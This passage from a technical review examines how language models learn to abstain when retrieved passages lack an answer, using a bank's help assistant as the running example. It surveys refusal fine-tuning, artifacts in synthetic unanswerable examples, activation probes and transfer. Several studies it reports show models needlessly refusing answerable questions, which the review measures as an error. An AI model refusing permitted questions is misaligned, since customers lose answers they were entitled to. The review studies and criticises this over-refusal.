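These scores understate how often the models abstained, because a model gets no credit for reporting missing information when the actual problem is that two passages contradict each other, even though it still avoids giving the customer a wrong answer. With a single passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason for only 54.1 percent of the defects it caught. It also refused over 60 percent of the questions it should have answered.

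Missing information, the defect most relevant to the bank's fee question, was one of the easier categories. But models also used the code for missing information as a default for other problems, which would make them look better at recognizing it than they are. In the test by Muhamed and colleagues, only 208 of the 1,506 cases with several passages had missing information, so the overall score on the 1,506 mostly reflects other defects.

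Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than a point. Training had a clearer effect. At every size, OLMo-2 models further trained on preferences between pairs of responses had higher refusal accuracy than versions only fine-tuned on examples.

### Training with good and bad passages

Adding some refusals to the training data may not be enough to teach a model to abstain. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with retrieved passages, replacing the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". After fine-tuning, abstentions fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent of test questions, and wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent. The other 1,600 examples all trained the model to answer. The researchers also kept the version of the model that gave the most correct answers, a choice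 that favors models that rarely abstain.

The passages in the training examples also matter. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions with different kinds of passages. In one version, every passage was irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. In another, every passage was helpful and the target was always the answer. A third combined the irrelevant-passage examples with answerable examples that had both helpful and irrelevant passages. They also trained a model with R-Tuning, which uses no passages. The percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals below are calculated from their results.

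| Training | Ten irrelevant passages | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 53 / 36 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 8 / 20 / 72 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 33 / 24 / 42 | 64 / 13 / 23 |
| Helpful passages only | 40 / 60 / 0 | 83 / 17 / 0 |
| Combination | 41 / 53 / 6 | 83 / 17 / 0 |

The original model answered 40 percent of the questions correctly without any passages, so irrelevant passages kept it from giving many correct answers it could otherwise give. Training on irrelevant passages recovered most of these lost answers and halved the wrong ones. However, when a helpful passage was present, the resulting model refused to answer 23 percent of questions, and its correct answers fell from 86 to 64 percent.

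This loss looks much smaller in Zhou and colleagues' own measure of overall accuracy, which drops from 86.3 to 78.7 percent. They labeled questions for refusal by testing what the model knew without passages, and kept those labels even when a passage supplied the answer, so a model still got credit for refusing those questions. The combination avoided needless refusals, but it hardly ever refused when all the passages were irrelevant.

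Another approach is to train on the same question with different amounts of evidence. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) builds four contexts for each question. Suppose a customer asks what Gold members pay to withdraw cash abroad. The answer depends on two facts: Gold members have the Traveler card, and withdrawing cash abroad with that card costs $1.

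| Level | Context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A page on mortgages | Abstain |
| 1 | Gold members have the Traveler card | Abstain |
| 2 | Both facts | "$1" |
| 3 | Both facts and the daily limit | "$1" |

For each level *i*, the method computes a score,

*sᵢ* = log *p*(answer) − log *p*(abstain),

which is positive when the model favors the answer. Besides ordinary training on the targets, it adds a penalty for the step from partial to sufficient evidence,

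max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂),

where *m* is a chosen margin. If the model sees only the first fact and gives "$1" a probability of 0.4 and abstention 0.2, then *s*₁ is log 2, or about 0.7. With a margin of 1, the first term is 1.7. The penalty disappears only when abstention leads by the full margin at level 1 and the answer does at level 2. Further terms discourage answering at level 0, losing confidence at level 3 and refusing ordinary answerable questions.

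Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 2,400 questions, each with four contexts. They compared their method with a simpler baseline that trains on the same contexts but treats each one separately, using a special rejection token. The baseline also uses the token's probability when generating an answer.

| Result (%) | Boundary training | Rejection token | Answerable examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
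| Abstained at levels 0 and 1 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 0 |
| Favored the answer at level 2 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Still favored it at level 3, without a large drop | 71.9 | 90.4 | 65.8 |
| First favored the answer at level 2 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 0 |
| Gave unsupported answers to new unanswerable questions | 9.5 | 10.1 | 77.8 |

Both methods greatly reduced unsupported answers compared with training only on answerable examples, so most of the benefit came from including insufficient contexts, and the extra penalties made little difference. Boundary training was 2.6 points better at switching at the right level and 0.6 points better on new unanswerable questions, but the rejection token was much better at keeping the answer when more text arrived. The rejection token also had a slightly higher F1 on ordinary questions (59.0 versus 58.4). These results come from one small model and one training run, so the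 small differences could be due to chance.

### Refusal training for a banking assistant

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) describe a system much like the bank's assistant. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer customers' questions from retrieved documents and cite its sources. They report that more than 40 financial institutions use the system. The training data includes 17,795 refusal examples from real banking conversations. Each example pairs a customer's question with passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer, and the target response is "I don't know".

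Katerenchuk and colleagues tried refusal shares from 10 to 30 percent and settled on 22 percent. Above 26 percent, the model declined many more questions it could have answered. The 22 percent figure appears to be the ratio of refusals to other examples, since refusals make up 18 percent of the full set of 98,648. All the refusals come in the second of two training stages, where they account for 46 percent of the examples. A developer who simply mixed in 22 percent refusals would therefore not be reproducing their method. When the researchers instead trained on all the data at once, the model refused 46.5 percent of test questions, and only 39 percent of those refusals were correct.

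On 258 questions from three institutions, the finished model said "I don't know" 12.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the original Gemma and 20.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues describe the 12.0 percent rate as well calibrated, but they don't report how many of the questions were unanswerable, so readers can't judge calibration from the rate alone. In a related experiment, a version trained in the same two stages refused 13.2 percent of the questions, and 56 percent of its refusals (about 19 of 34) were correct.

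The researchers also compared the model with its predecessor on 3,297 customer queries at a large US credit union, using the same search component and documents. The share of queries resolved rose from 77.4 to 84.5 percent. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5 to 62.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The older production model was smaller and built on Mistral 7B, so the improvement can't be attributed to the refusal examples. A query can also count as resolved when the answer is wrong, because a customer who believes the answer may have no reason to ask for a person.

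### When the model remembers what the documents lack

Whether the assistant should answer the IBAN question from memory depends on what the assistant is for, and researchers score such answers differently. Foo and colleagues count any answer without supporting context as a failure to abstain, even if it is true, so "DE" would be a mistake. Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as an error if the model could have answered from memory.

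A chatbot that answers questions about a bank's fees or a government's immigration rules is safer relying only on its documents, because an answer from memory may be out of date and can't be traced to a page. In Foo and colleagues' experiment, at most a third of the answers given without the relevant fact were partly or fully correct. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a chatbot with that record would do better to abstain whenever it lacks the relevant fact.

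A general-purpose assistant would lose more under this policy. Joren and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 59.5 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Such an assistant can instead answer from memory when it is confident, preferably telling the user that the answer didn't come from the documents.

Zhou and colleagues tested a system that measures the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved passages. Low uncertainty without the passages suggests that the model knows the answer, and a change in uncertainty when they are added helps show whether they are useful. The system considers refusing only if neither the model's own knowledge nor the passages seem to provide the answer. When the model trained on irrelevant passages was given ten such passages, needless refusals fell from 46.2 percent with a single uncertainty threshold to 17.6 percent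 with this system. The share of responses that were either correct answers or appropriate refusals rose from 67.3 to 72.9 percent.

A bank could combine the two policies by allowing answers from memory to general questions, such as the one about IBANs, and requiring a supporting page for anything about its own products. It would have to decide this before creating the training data. When the retrieved passage is irrelevant but the model already knows the answer, Zhou and colleagues' method trains it to answer, while FinRAG-12B's refusal examples train it to say "I don't know".

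## Do detectors trained on artificial negatives learn artifacts?

FinRAG-12B's refusal examples came from real banking conversations, but most developers have no such collection. They instead make unanswerable examples by deleting passages, swapping them or editing questions. Each method can leave a perturbation artifact, a cue that marks these examples as unanswerable. A detector that relies on this cue will do well on test questions made the same way but may still fail on real ones, such as a bank customer's question about skiing.

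### Training on random passages

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a clear case of this in T5, an older language model. They fine-tuned it on questions from Natural Questions, pairing some with a passage that contained the answer and others with a random passage and the target "unanswerable".

They then had ChatGPT write two kinds of test passage. For the question "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", one passage praises the performance without naming the actor. The other describes Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, painting in a Dublin apartment, without mentioning the role. Neither passage answers the question, so the model should abstain on both. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did.

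| Negatives used in training | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0 | 1.1 | 68.1 |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

A smaller version of T5 showed the same pattern, with 0.8 and 99.9 percent in the middle column.

The model had probably learned to check whether the passage and the question were about the same subject. This rule fits nearly every training example, because a passage that answers the question almost always shares its subject and a random passage almost never does. The rule stops working once training includes SQuAD 2.0's negatives, which people wrote to resemble answerable questions about the same paragraph.

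Word overlap doesn't explain the last column. The passage about Gleeson's painting has little in common with the question, so a model that checked only for a shared subject should have abstained about 98 percent of the time. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that the model recognized an answer it had already learned. In another test, the passages discussed the question and then mentioned the correct answer without connecting the two, and T5 copied that answer 70.7 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the answer with a different name, T5 copied that name 60.2 percent of the time. Familiarity therefore seems to account for only about ten percentage points of the copying.

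The 99.9 percent is also less conclusive than it looks. The test passages were only a sentence or two long, and the example about King Joffrey names no actor, so a model could abstain just because it found nothing to copy. The figures also cover only unanswerable pairs, so a model that abstained on everything ChatGPT wrote would have scored 100 percent.

### Deleting the passage

Deleting the passage is even easier than swapping it. In their October 2026 study of training negatives, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a developer could train on such negatives and then correct the damage by calibrating on better ones.

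They trained two probes each for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Both probes were trained on the same questions, labels and answerable examples. For the unanswerable questions, one probe's training prompts included the original passage, which was on the right subject but lacked the answer. The other probe's prompts had a blank in place of the passage. The researchers then calibrated both probes on the same labeled examples, with all passages in place, and tested them on 1,312 questions from new SQuAD 2.0 articles.

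| Model | Passages of training negatives | AUROC | Brier loss | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Kept | 0.947 | 0.088 | 0.888 |
| Qwen | Deleted | 0.923 | 0.106 | 0.864 |
| Gemma | Kept | 0.934 | 0.099 | 0.867 |
| Gemma | Deleted | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.823 |

Keeping the passages reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.7 to 5.3 percent for Qwen and from 9.6 to 6.6 percent for Gemma. Calibration can't remove this difference, because it rescales a probe's scores without changing their order. If a probe scores the skiing question, which the help pages don't answer, above one they do answer, it will still do so after calibration.

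Probes trained on deleted passages had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in cross-validation on such negatives. With the original passages restored, the AUROC fell to between 0.534 and 0.924, depending on the model and layer. A developer who tested only on deleted passages would not see this drop.

Still, these probes had learned more than whether a passage was present. Every question in the final test came with a passage, so a probe that detected only missing text would have had an AUROC of 0.5. At a well-chosen layer, the probes kept most of the useful signal despite the crude training data, unlike the fine-tuned T5.

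Zhang and colleagues also used the probes to decide which of each model's answers to withhold. Keeping the passages in training raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set from 78.7 to 82.7 for Qwen and from 76.9 to 78.9 for Gemma. Qwen's probe withheld 558 exactly correct answers when trained with the passages and 1,060 when trained without them, but it also withheld fewer answers to unanswerable questions (762 compared with 864). Qwen scored 81.5 without any probe, and the 1.2-point gain over that score could be due to chance.

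### When the advantage reverses

The benefit of keeping the passages depended on the type of probe and the layer. The probes above used logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed direction, the average activation for answerable examples minus the average for unanswerable ones. The table shows how much keeping the passages reduced Brier loss, in thousandths, when each probe was combined with the probability that the model assigns to the abstention response. A negative number means that deleting the passages gave a lower loss.

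| Probe and layer | SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | RepLiQA, Qwen | RepLiQA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, selected layer | 9.9 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| Logistic, final layer | −0.8 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Fixed direction, selected layer | 1.5 | −3.3 | 7.2 | −3.7 |
| Fixed direction, final layer | −0.3 | 1.1 | −3.1 | −0.8 |

Keeping the passages helped in ten of the sixteen cases, and the losses in the other six were small. The researchers had chosen the layer based on how well logistic probes performed on it, which may have put the fixed direction at a disadvantage. Deleting a passage changes both the input's length and its content, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

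### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

In a separate experiment, the ranking was nearly perfect but the threshold failed. Zhang and colleagues adapted short scenarios about two people. In one, a teenager and a middle-aged man are interviewed about new technology, and the question is which of them found it too exhausting. The background doesn't contain the answer, so they added a sentence giving it to make the question answerable. For negatives, they either left the background unchanged or added an irrelevant sentence about each person carrying a small notebook or bag. The irrelevant sentence made the prompt exactly as long as the one with the answer.

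They tested the probes on new scenarios in which every negative contained an irrelevant sentence. The irrelevant sentence in training was the one about the notebook. The middle column below shows ranking within each scenario, and the last two show balanced accuracy.

| Model | Training negatives | AUROC within scenarios | Original threshold | Threshold reset on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
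| Qwen | Background alone | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.898 |
| Qwen | Irrelevant sentence | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.969 |
| Gemma | Background alone | 1.000 | 0.589 | 0.920 |
| Gemma | Irrelevant sentence | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.935 |

Suppose training sets the threshold at 1, and in a new scenario the version with the answer scores 5 and the irrelevant one scores 3. The probe ranks them correctly but labels both answerable. Raising the threshold to 4 fixes this, but moving the threshold would not have fixed the SQuAD 2.0 probes' ranking errors.

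After the threshold was reset, training on irrelevant sentences still gave the higher balanced accuracy for both models, though for Gemma the difference could be due to chance. The experiment provides little evidence about understanding, because a classifier given only the individual words of the context, without the question, also exceeded 0.989 after its threshold was reset.

### Testing for shortcuts

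That word classifier is a control test, which checks whether a detector could have reached its score without doing the intended task. Four kinds of control test are useful here.

| Control | Method | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Train a classifier that never sees the passage | The question's wording predicts the label |
| Word counts | Give a classifier only the lengths of the question and passage | Length predicts the label |
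| Matched pairs | Pair an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same passage, or add text of equal length | The passage's subject, style or length predicts the label |
| Held-out perturbation | Leave one way of making negatives out of training, then test on it | The detector recognizes only the edits it has seen |

The first two controls gave very different results on Zhang and colleagues' two datasets. RepLiQA's questions are about fictional documents written by people, so a model can't have memorized the answers. The table compares balanced accuracy for text classifiers and probes, with the original passages kept in training.

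| Classifier | RepLiQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.905 | 0.543 |
| Number of words in the question and passage | 0.953 | 0.527 |
| Probe on Qwen | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| Probe on Gemma | 0.868 | 0.867 |

On RepLiQA, a classifier given only the question predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.982, and one using two word counts had a higher balanced accuracy than either probe. Inventing the documents prevented memorization, but the labels could still be predicted from the questions. On SQuAD 2.0, the text classifiers did little better than guessing, so the probes there must have used something else.

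Even the word-count classifier did better when the unanswerable training examples kept their passages. When those passages were deleted, its balanced accuracy on RepLiQA was 0.753, probably because it had learned to label empty passages "unanswerable" and the test had no empty passages. Improvement from better negatives therefore does not by itself show that a detector understands the text.

A leak like this could explain a result in *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small set of added weights in Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a passage was sufficient. After training on RepLiQA, the model judged 99.7 percent of RepLiQA's test questions correctly but only 69.4 percent of SQuAD 2.0's. The untrained model got 85.6 percent on SQuAD 2.0 when asked whether the passage was sufficient. A fixed direction computed from RepLiQA got 83.7 percent on SQuAD 2.0, helped by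 a threshold reset on SQuAD 2.0 questions. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also found that fixed directions transferred better than trained classifiers to three of four datasets. Methods that fit fewer parameters may be less able to learn a dataset's peculiarities.

SQuAD 2.0 was the cleaner test partly because its questions were matched in pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose one answerable and one unanswerable question for each paragraph, so the paragraph alone couldn't predict the label. Matching the scenarios by length wasn't enough, because their wording still revealed the label.

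A control rules out only the cues its classifier can find. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* used BERT instead of word frequencies for its question-only classifier. The classifier beat the majority-label baseline by 13 points on SQuAD 2.0, about the same margin as on two sets of naturally occurring questions.

### Holding out one kind of edit

The best example of a held-out perturbation comes from a related task, checking numerical claims against evidence. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) made true claims false by altering their numbers in six ways. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all six kinds of edit, then trained more copies, each with one kind left out. The table shows the percentage of altered claims that each version classified as false.

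| Edit to the number | No fine-tuning | Trained on all six edits | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value with "about" | 85.1 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Wrong range | 82.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| Random number | 87.0 | 99.5 | 94.0 |
| Wrong value, switched between digits and words | 69.6 | 96.3 | 62.0 |
| Inverted value | 27.3 | 98.1 | 67.3 |
| Digits replaced with "#" | 8.9 | 100.0 | 13.4 |

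Leaving any one of the first three edits out of training did little harm, perhaps because all three produce a visibly different number and training on one prepares the model for the others. But a model trained without "#" symbols improved very little at handling them.

Of the six edits, hiding digits is the closest to missing information, since the evidence can't contradict a number that isn't there. The model trained on the other five edits accepted 87 percent of the claims with hidden digits as true. The model trained on all six rejected every one, but it may have learned only that "#" means "false". A system trained to spot unanswerable questions could similarly learn one rule for each kind of edit in its training data.

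Training on a single kind of edit was sometimes worse than no training. A copy of the model trained only on original claims and claims with "#" symbols caught 18 to 39 percent of each of the other five kinds of edit. The untrained model did better on all five, though by less than a percentage point on inverted values. These results come from single training runs, and the test included only 52 inverted values.

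### Different edits produce different behavior

Models that haven't been trained on a particular kind of negative also respond differently to different edits. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) tested six models on three sets of science questions and on SQuAD 2.0. They either removed each question's passage or replaced it with one from a random question. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o abstained on questions that the original passages answered.

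| Dataset | Original passage | No passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical abstracts) | 30.1 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| QASPER (computer science papers) | 41.1 | 97.5 | 94.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedical yes-or-no questions) | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 |

On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o abstained every time when given a random passage, but less than half the time when the passage was left blank. An irrelevant passage may signal that something has gone wrong, whereas a question with no passage looks like an ordinary request to answer from memory. Deleted and random passages therefore aren't interchangeable as negatives, even though the evidence is missing in both cases.

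On BioASQ, none of the six models ever abstained when given a random passage. Wen and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's errors and found that it tended to answer "no" instead. The prompt was partly responsible, since it told models to answer yes-or-no questions with only "Yes" or "No". When the researchers removed that instruction, two of the models that had almost never abstained on these questions abstained much more often.

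A model can answer correctly without the passage. In a sample of 20 BioASQ questions that GPT-3.5 answered with no passage, about 90 percent of the answers were correct. Turning such questions into negatives by deleting their passages would train the model to refuse questions it can answer correctly.

Image questions allow a stricter test. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) used a dataset whose creators had edited questions or pictures in five ways, such as replacing a word or hiding part of the image, and labeled each result as answerable or not. Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 examples so that exactly half of those with each type of edit were still answerable, which meant a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing the edit.

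Under these conditions, every method performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54. The methods used the confidence and activations of InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, as well as the match between question and picture, and several combinations of these signals. A small neural network trained on the activations reached 0.77 on its training examples but 0.51 on the test set, so it had mostly memorized the examples.

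They also hid the part of the picture that the question was about, which lowered the model's confidence in its original answer by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they hid a random area of the same size. The model was clearly using the relevant part, but the size of the drop was no better than guessing at predicting whether the question could be answered. Similarly, the bank's assistant might base its answer about skiing entirely on the travel insurance page, even though the page doesn't settle the question.

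The study is too limited to show that detectors work only when edits reveal the label. It covers one older model with fixed weights, and its procedure found a region to hide for only 54.7 percent of the test examples. It also made no comparison with a set in which the edits did predict the label, so the near-chance scores could reflect a weak model or an unusually hard dataset.

### Do harder negatives teach a model to look for the answer?

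Training on SQuAD 2.0's negatives stopped T5 from relying on a shared subject, but models trained on them can still fail on much simpler questions. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, fine-tuned BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on questions about when and where events in a single sentence took place. Given only "John was born in New York", for example, a system can't determine where John married or when he was born. The sentence contains a tempting wrong answer to the first question, New York, but none to the second because it has no date.

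The model abstained on 78 percent of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. On the new questions, it abstained on 21 percent of those with a plausible wrong answer in the text and only 28 percent of those without one. SQuAD 2.0's writers had to make sure each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer, so the model may have trained on few paragraphs without one. The new contexts were also much shorter than the training paragraphs.

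Sulem and colleagues got better results by first training BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each version abstained.

| Training before SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | New, tempting answer | New, no tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| Implies, contradicts or neither | 79.2 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
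| Contradicts or not | 81.1 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The first two versions differ by less than a point on SQuAD 2.0 but by 47 points in the last column. The third version did best on SQuAD 2.0 but would have been the wrong choice for the new questions. The "neither" label probably helped because it covers sentences that the text neither supports nor rules out, which is close to what makes a question unanswerable.

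These results seem to conflict with T5's near-perfect scores after training on SQuAD 2.0. T5 was larger and had also trained on random passages, and ChatGPT's vague passages may have been easier.

Detectors trained on negatives made by other procedures don't transfer reliably either. Models trained on the automatically generated questions in *AGent* did better than SQuAD 2.0-trained models on unanswerable questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but worse on those from SQuAD 2.0.

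Adding SQuAD 2.0's examples can lower accuracy when the task has a different form. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, trained BERT to judge whether a sentence contains part of the answer to a conversational question, then combined its scores across passages. With the extra examples, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 77.9 percent for sentences and from 63.4 to 67.6 percent for passages, but the best accuracy for sets of three passages fell from 89.1 to 84.8 percent. Lajewska and Balog suspect that SQuAD 2.0 taught the classifier to expect short answers within a single sentence. The 89.1 percent is weak evidence of skill, because labeling every set answerable would have scored 88.9 percent.

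In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) suspected that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if it doesn't contain the answer, even if another sentence does. Suppose a customer asks, "Which card is free to use abroad?" and the help page reads, "The Traveler card has no charges outside the country. The Basic card is not free to use abroad." The first sentence gives the answer, but the second shares far more words with the question, so a model following this rule would abstain.

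Tran and colleagues added sentences of the second kind to passages that answered their questions. The F1 scores of the three models they tested fell by 57 to 61 points. The models switched from a correct answer to an abstention on 38 to 45 percent of the questions, as the suspected rule predicts. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on another 18 to 23 percent, which the rule doesn't explain.

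Another experiment by Tran and colleagues supports a more favorable reading. They added misleading sentences without the "not", such as a sentence about a body of water to the west when the question asked about one to the east. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 had F1 scores of 55 to 59, compared with 64 to 71 for models trained on the original SQuAD, largely because they abstained on questions they could have answered. When prevented from abstaining, they scored 70 to 76, better than the models that had never seen an unanswerable question. Training on harder negatives had made them better at rejecting a misleading sentence, but they often then abstained instead of returning to the sentence that held the answer.

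## Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects and new kinds of missing knowledge?

A bank can't anticipate every query, so its assistant's training has to carry over to cases it didn't include. These cases might come from a new dataset, as when an assistant trained on questions about cards has to handle help pages about mortgages. They might also lack an answer for a new reason. An assistant that learned to notice when a page doesn't list a fee may not notice that nobody knows what mortgage rates will be in ten years. The form of interaction can change too, if customers describe their problems over several messages instead of asking complete questions.

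Researchers use "transfer" for carryover both to new subjects and to new kinds of missing knowledge, and test scores often mix the two. Scores on AbstentionBench, where Arora and colleagues tested GracefulRL, are one example. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) partly separates them by testing underspecified questions on their own as well as AbstentionBench's mixture.

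### A direction made from two averages

A fixed direction is one of the simplest kinds of probe. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva recorded a model's activations **h** just before it replied to answerable and unanswerable questions, each with a passage, and computed

**v** = mean(**h** | unanswerable) − mean(**h** | answerable).

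To score a new question, they scaled **v** to length 1, multiplied each of its numbers by the matching number in the question's activations, and added up the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 5) for unanswerable questions and (2, 1) for answerable ones. Then **v** is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so the scaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). A question with activations (4, 3) scores 0.6 · 4 + 0.8 · 3 = 4.8. The two averages score 7.0 and 2.0, so a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, would label this question unanswerable.

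Each layer of the model and each position in the text gives a different direction. To choose one, the researchers added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the odds of a reply beginning with "unanswerable". They set the threshold using labeled validation questions.

A comparison of the direction with a logistic regression classifier trained on the activations used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and four datasets. For Llama, when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the classifier caught 87 percent of unanswerable questions and the direction caught 84 percent. On other datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 percent across the two models, while the direction's fell by 7.4 percent.

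Recall alone may exaggerate this difference. A detector that becomes less likely to label questions unanswerable loses recall, but it also mislabels fewer answerable questions. F1 averaged over both classes reflects both effects. On that measure, the direction transferred better than the classifier to three of the datasets, by 1.8 to 11.9 percent, while the classifier transferred better to the fourth, MuSiQue, by 8.4 to 12.2 percent.

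Much of the direction's remaining loss came from the threshold. Its scores still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on new datasets, but the best threshold changed. When Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labeled questions from each new dataset, the direction performed within 2.6 percent, on average, of directions computed from that dataset. They didn't reset the classifier's threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the classifier's loss came from its threshold.

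Adding the direction to the models' activations at the highest strength tested made the models abstain on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions and 95.2 percent of answerable ones. The direction therefore affects abstention, but this doesn't show that it represents missing information, because a direction that represents a general tendency to decline would have the same effect.

### Fine-tuning compared with simply asking

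Luo and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned weights, called an adapter, on transfers other than RepLiQA to SQuAD 2.0. Across four datasets, they compared the adapter in Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed direction and with asking the untrained model whether a passage was sufficient. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments, and the last four columns break down the transfer average by test dataset.

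| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets, average | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue, curated | MuSiQue, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3 | 71.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 58.9 | 53.5 |
| Fixed direction | 82.5 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 91.2 | 68.9 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 57.5 |

The adapter was the best method on the dataset it was trained on but, on average, the worst on the others. It still did better than asking on both versions of MuSiQue, where the untrained model did little better than guessing. On SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, where asking already worked well, training the adapter on a different dataset lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Across this model and three others, the adapter's average on datasets it wasn't trained on ranged from 2.3 points below asking to 2.7 points above it, while the direction's average was 8.8 to 12.5 points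 above asking.

Luo and colleagues set the direction's threshold at the median score of unlabeled questions from the new dataset, which works because exactly half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable. The adapter and the untrained model had to use their own cut-offs. The direction's advantage would rarely be available in practice. If only 10 of every 100 questions to the bank were unanswerable, a median threshold would still flag 50, so even with a perfect ranking, the assistant would refuse 40 questions it could have answered.

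Another of their experiments suggests that the threshold matters a great deal. They trained a small network that edits the model's activations so that the model either picks one of two answers or says it can't answer. After training on MuSiQue, the edited model chose correctly on 68.2 percent of items from HellaSwag, a test of picking the more plausible ending. Resetting the threshold to match the known share of unanswerable items raised this to 74.4 percent. But the untrained model reached 78.4 percent with a prompt offering the same three choices and a threshold set the same way, so training on MuSiQue had no net benefit on HellaSwag.

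More varied training data gave the same improvement as resetting the threshold. When half of the examples came from MuSiQue and half from another dataset, with the total number unchanged, the network reached 74.4 percent without any threshold adjustment.

### Why a closer fit can transfer less

A trained classifier learns whichever combination of activations best separates its training examples, including features found only in that dataset. Suppose one number in the activations reflects whether the passage lacks the answer. Its average differs by 2 between answerable and unanswerable questions, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Another number reflects a quirk of the dataset, such as slightly odd phrasing in the unanswerable questions. Its average differs by only 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so it separates the groups almost perfectly.

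A direction made from averages weights each number by its difference, giving weights of 2 and 0.5. The best linear classifier also divides by the variance, giving 2/1 = 2 and 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the AUROC is as follows.

| Method | Weight on missing answer | Weight on quirk | AUROC in training | AUROC on data without the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
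| Difference of averages | 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Best linear classifier | 2 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The classifier relies almost entirely on the quirk, so it is nearly perfect in training and much worse elsewhere. An adapter has many more weights, which give it more ways to fit such quirks. A direction can also pick up a quirk if the quirk's average differs greatly between the two groups, as it might when every negative in the training set has an empty passage.

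Transfer also depends on the model. Luo and colleagues computed a direction from each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the smaller model, one direction scored 0.47 on RepLiQA, slightly worse than guessing.

### New reasons for having no answer

In all these comparisons, the information was missing from a supplied text. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between three reasons for having no answer, with two datasets for each.

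| Reason | Datasets | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves something out | Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) and UMWP, both math problems | "How much interest will I earn this year?" with no balance given |
| The passage leaves something out | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | A question about skiing, with a page that never mentions it |
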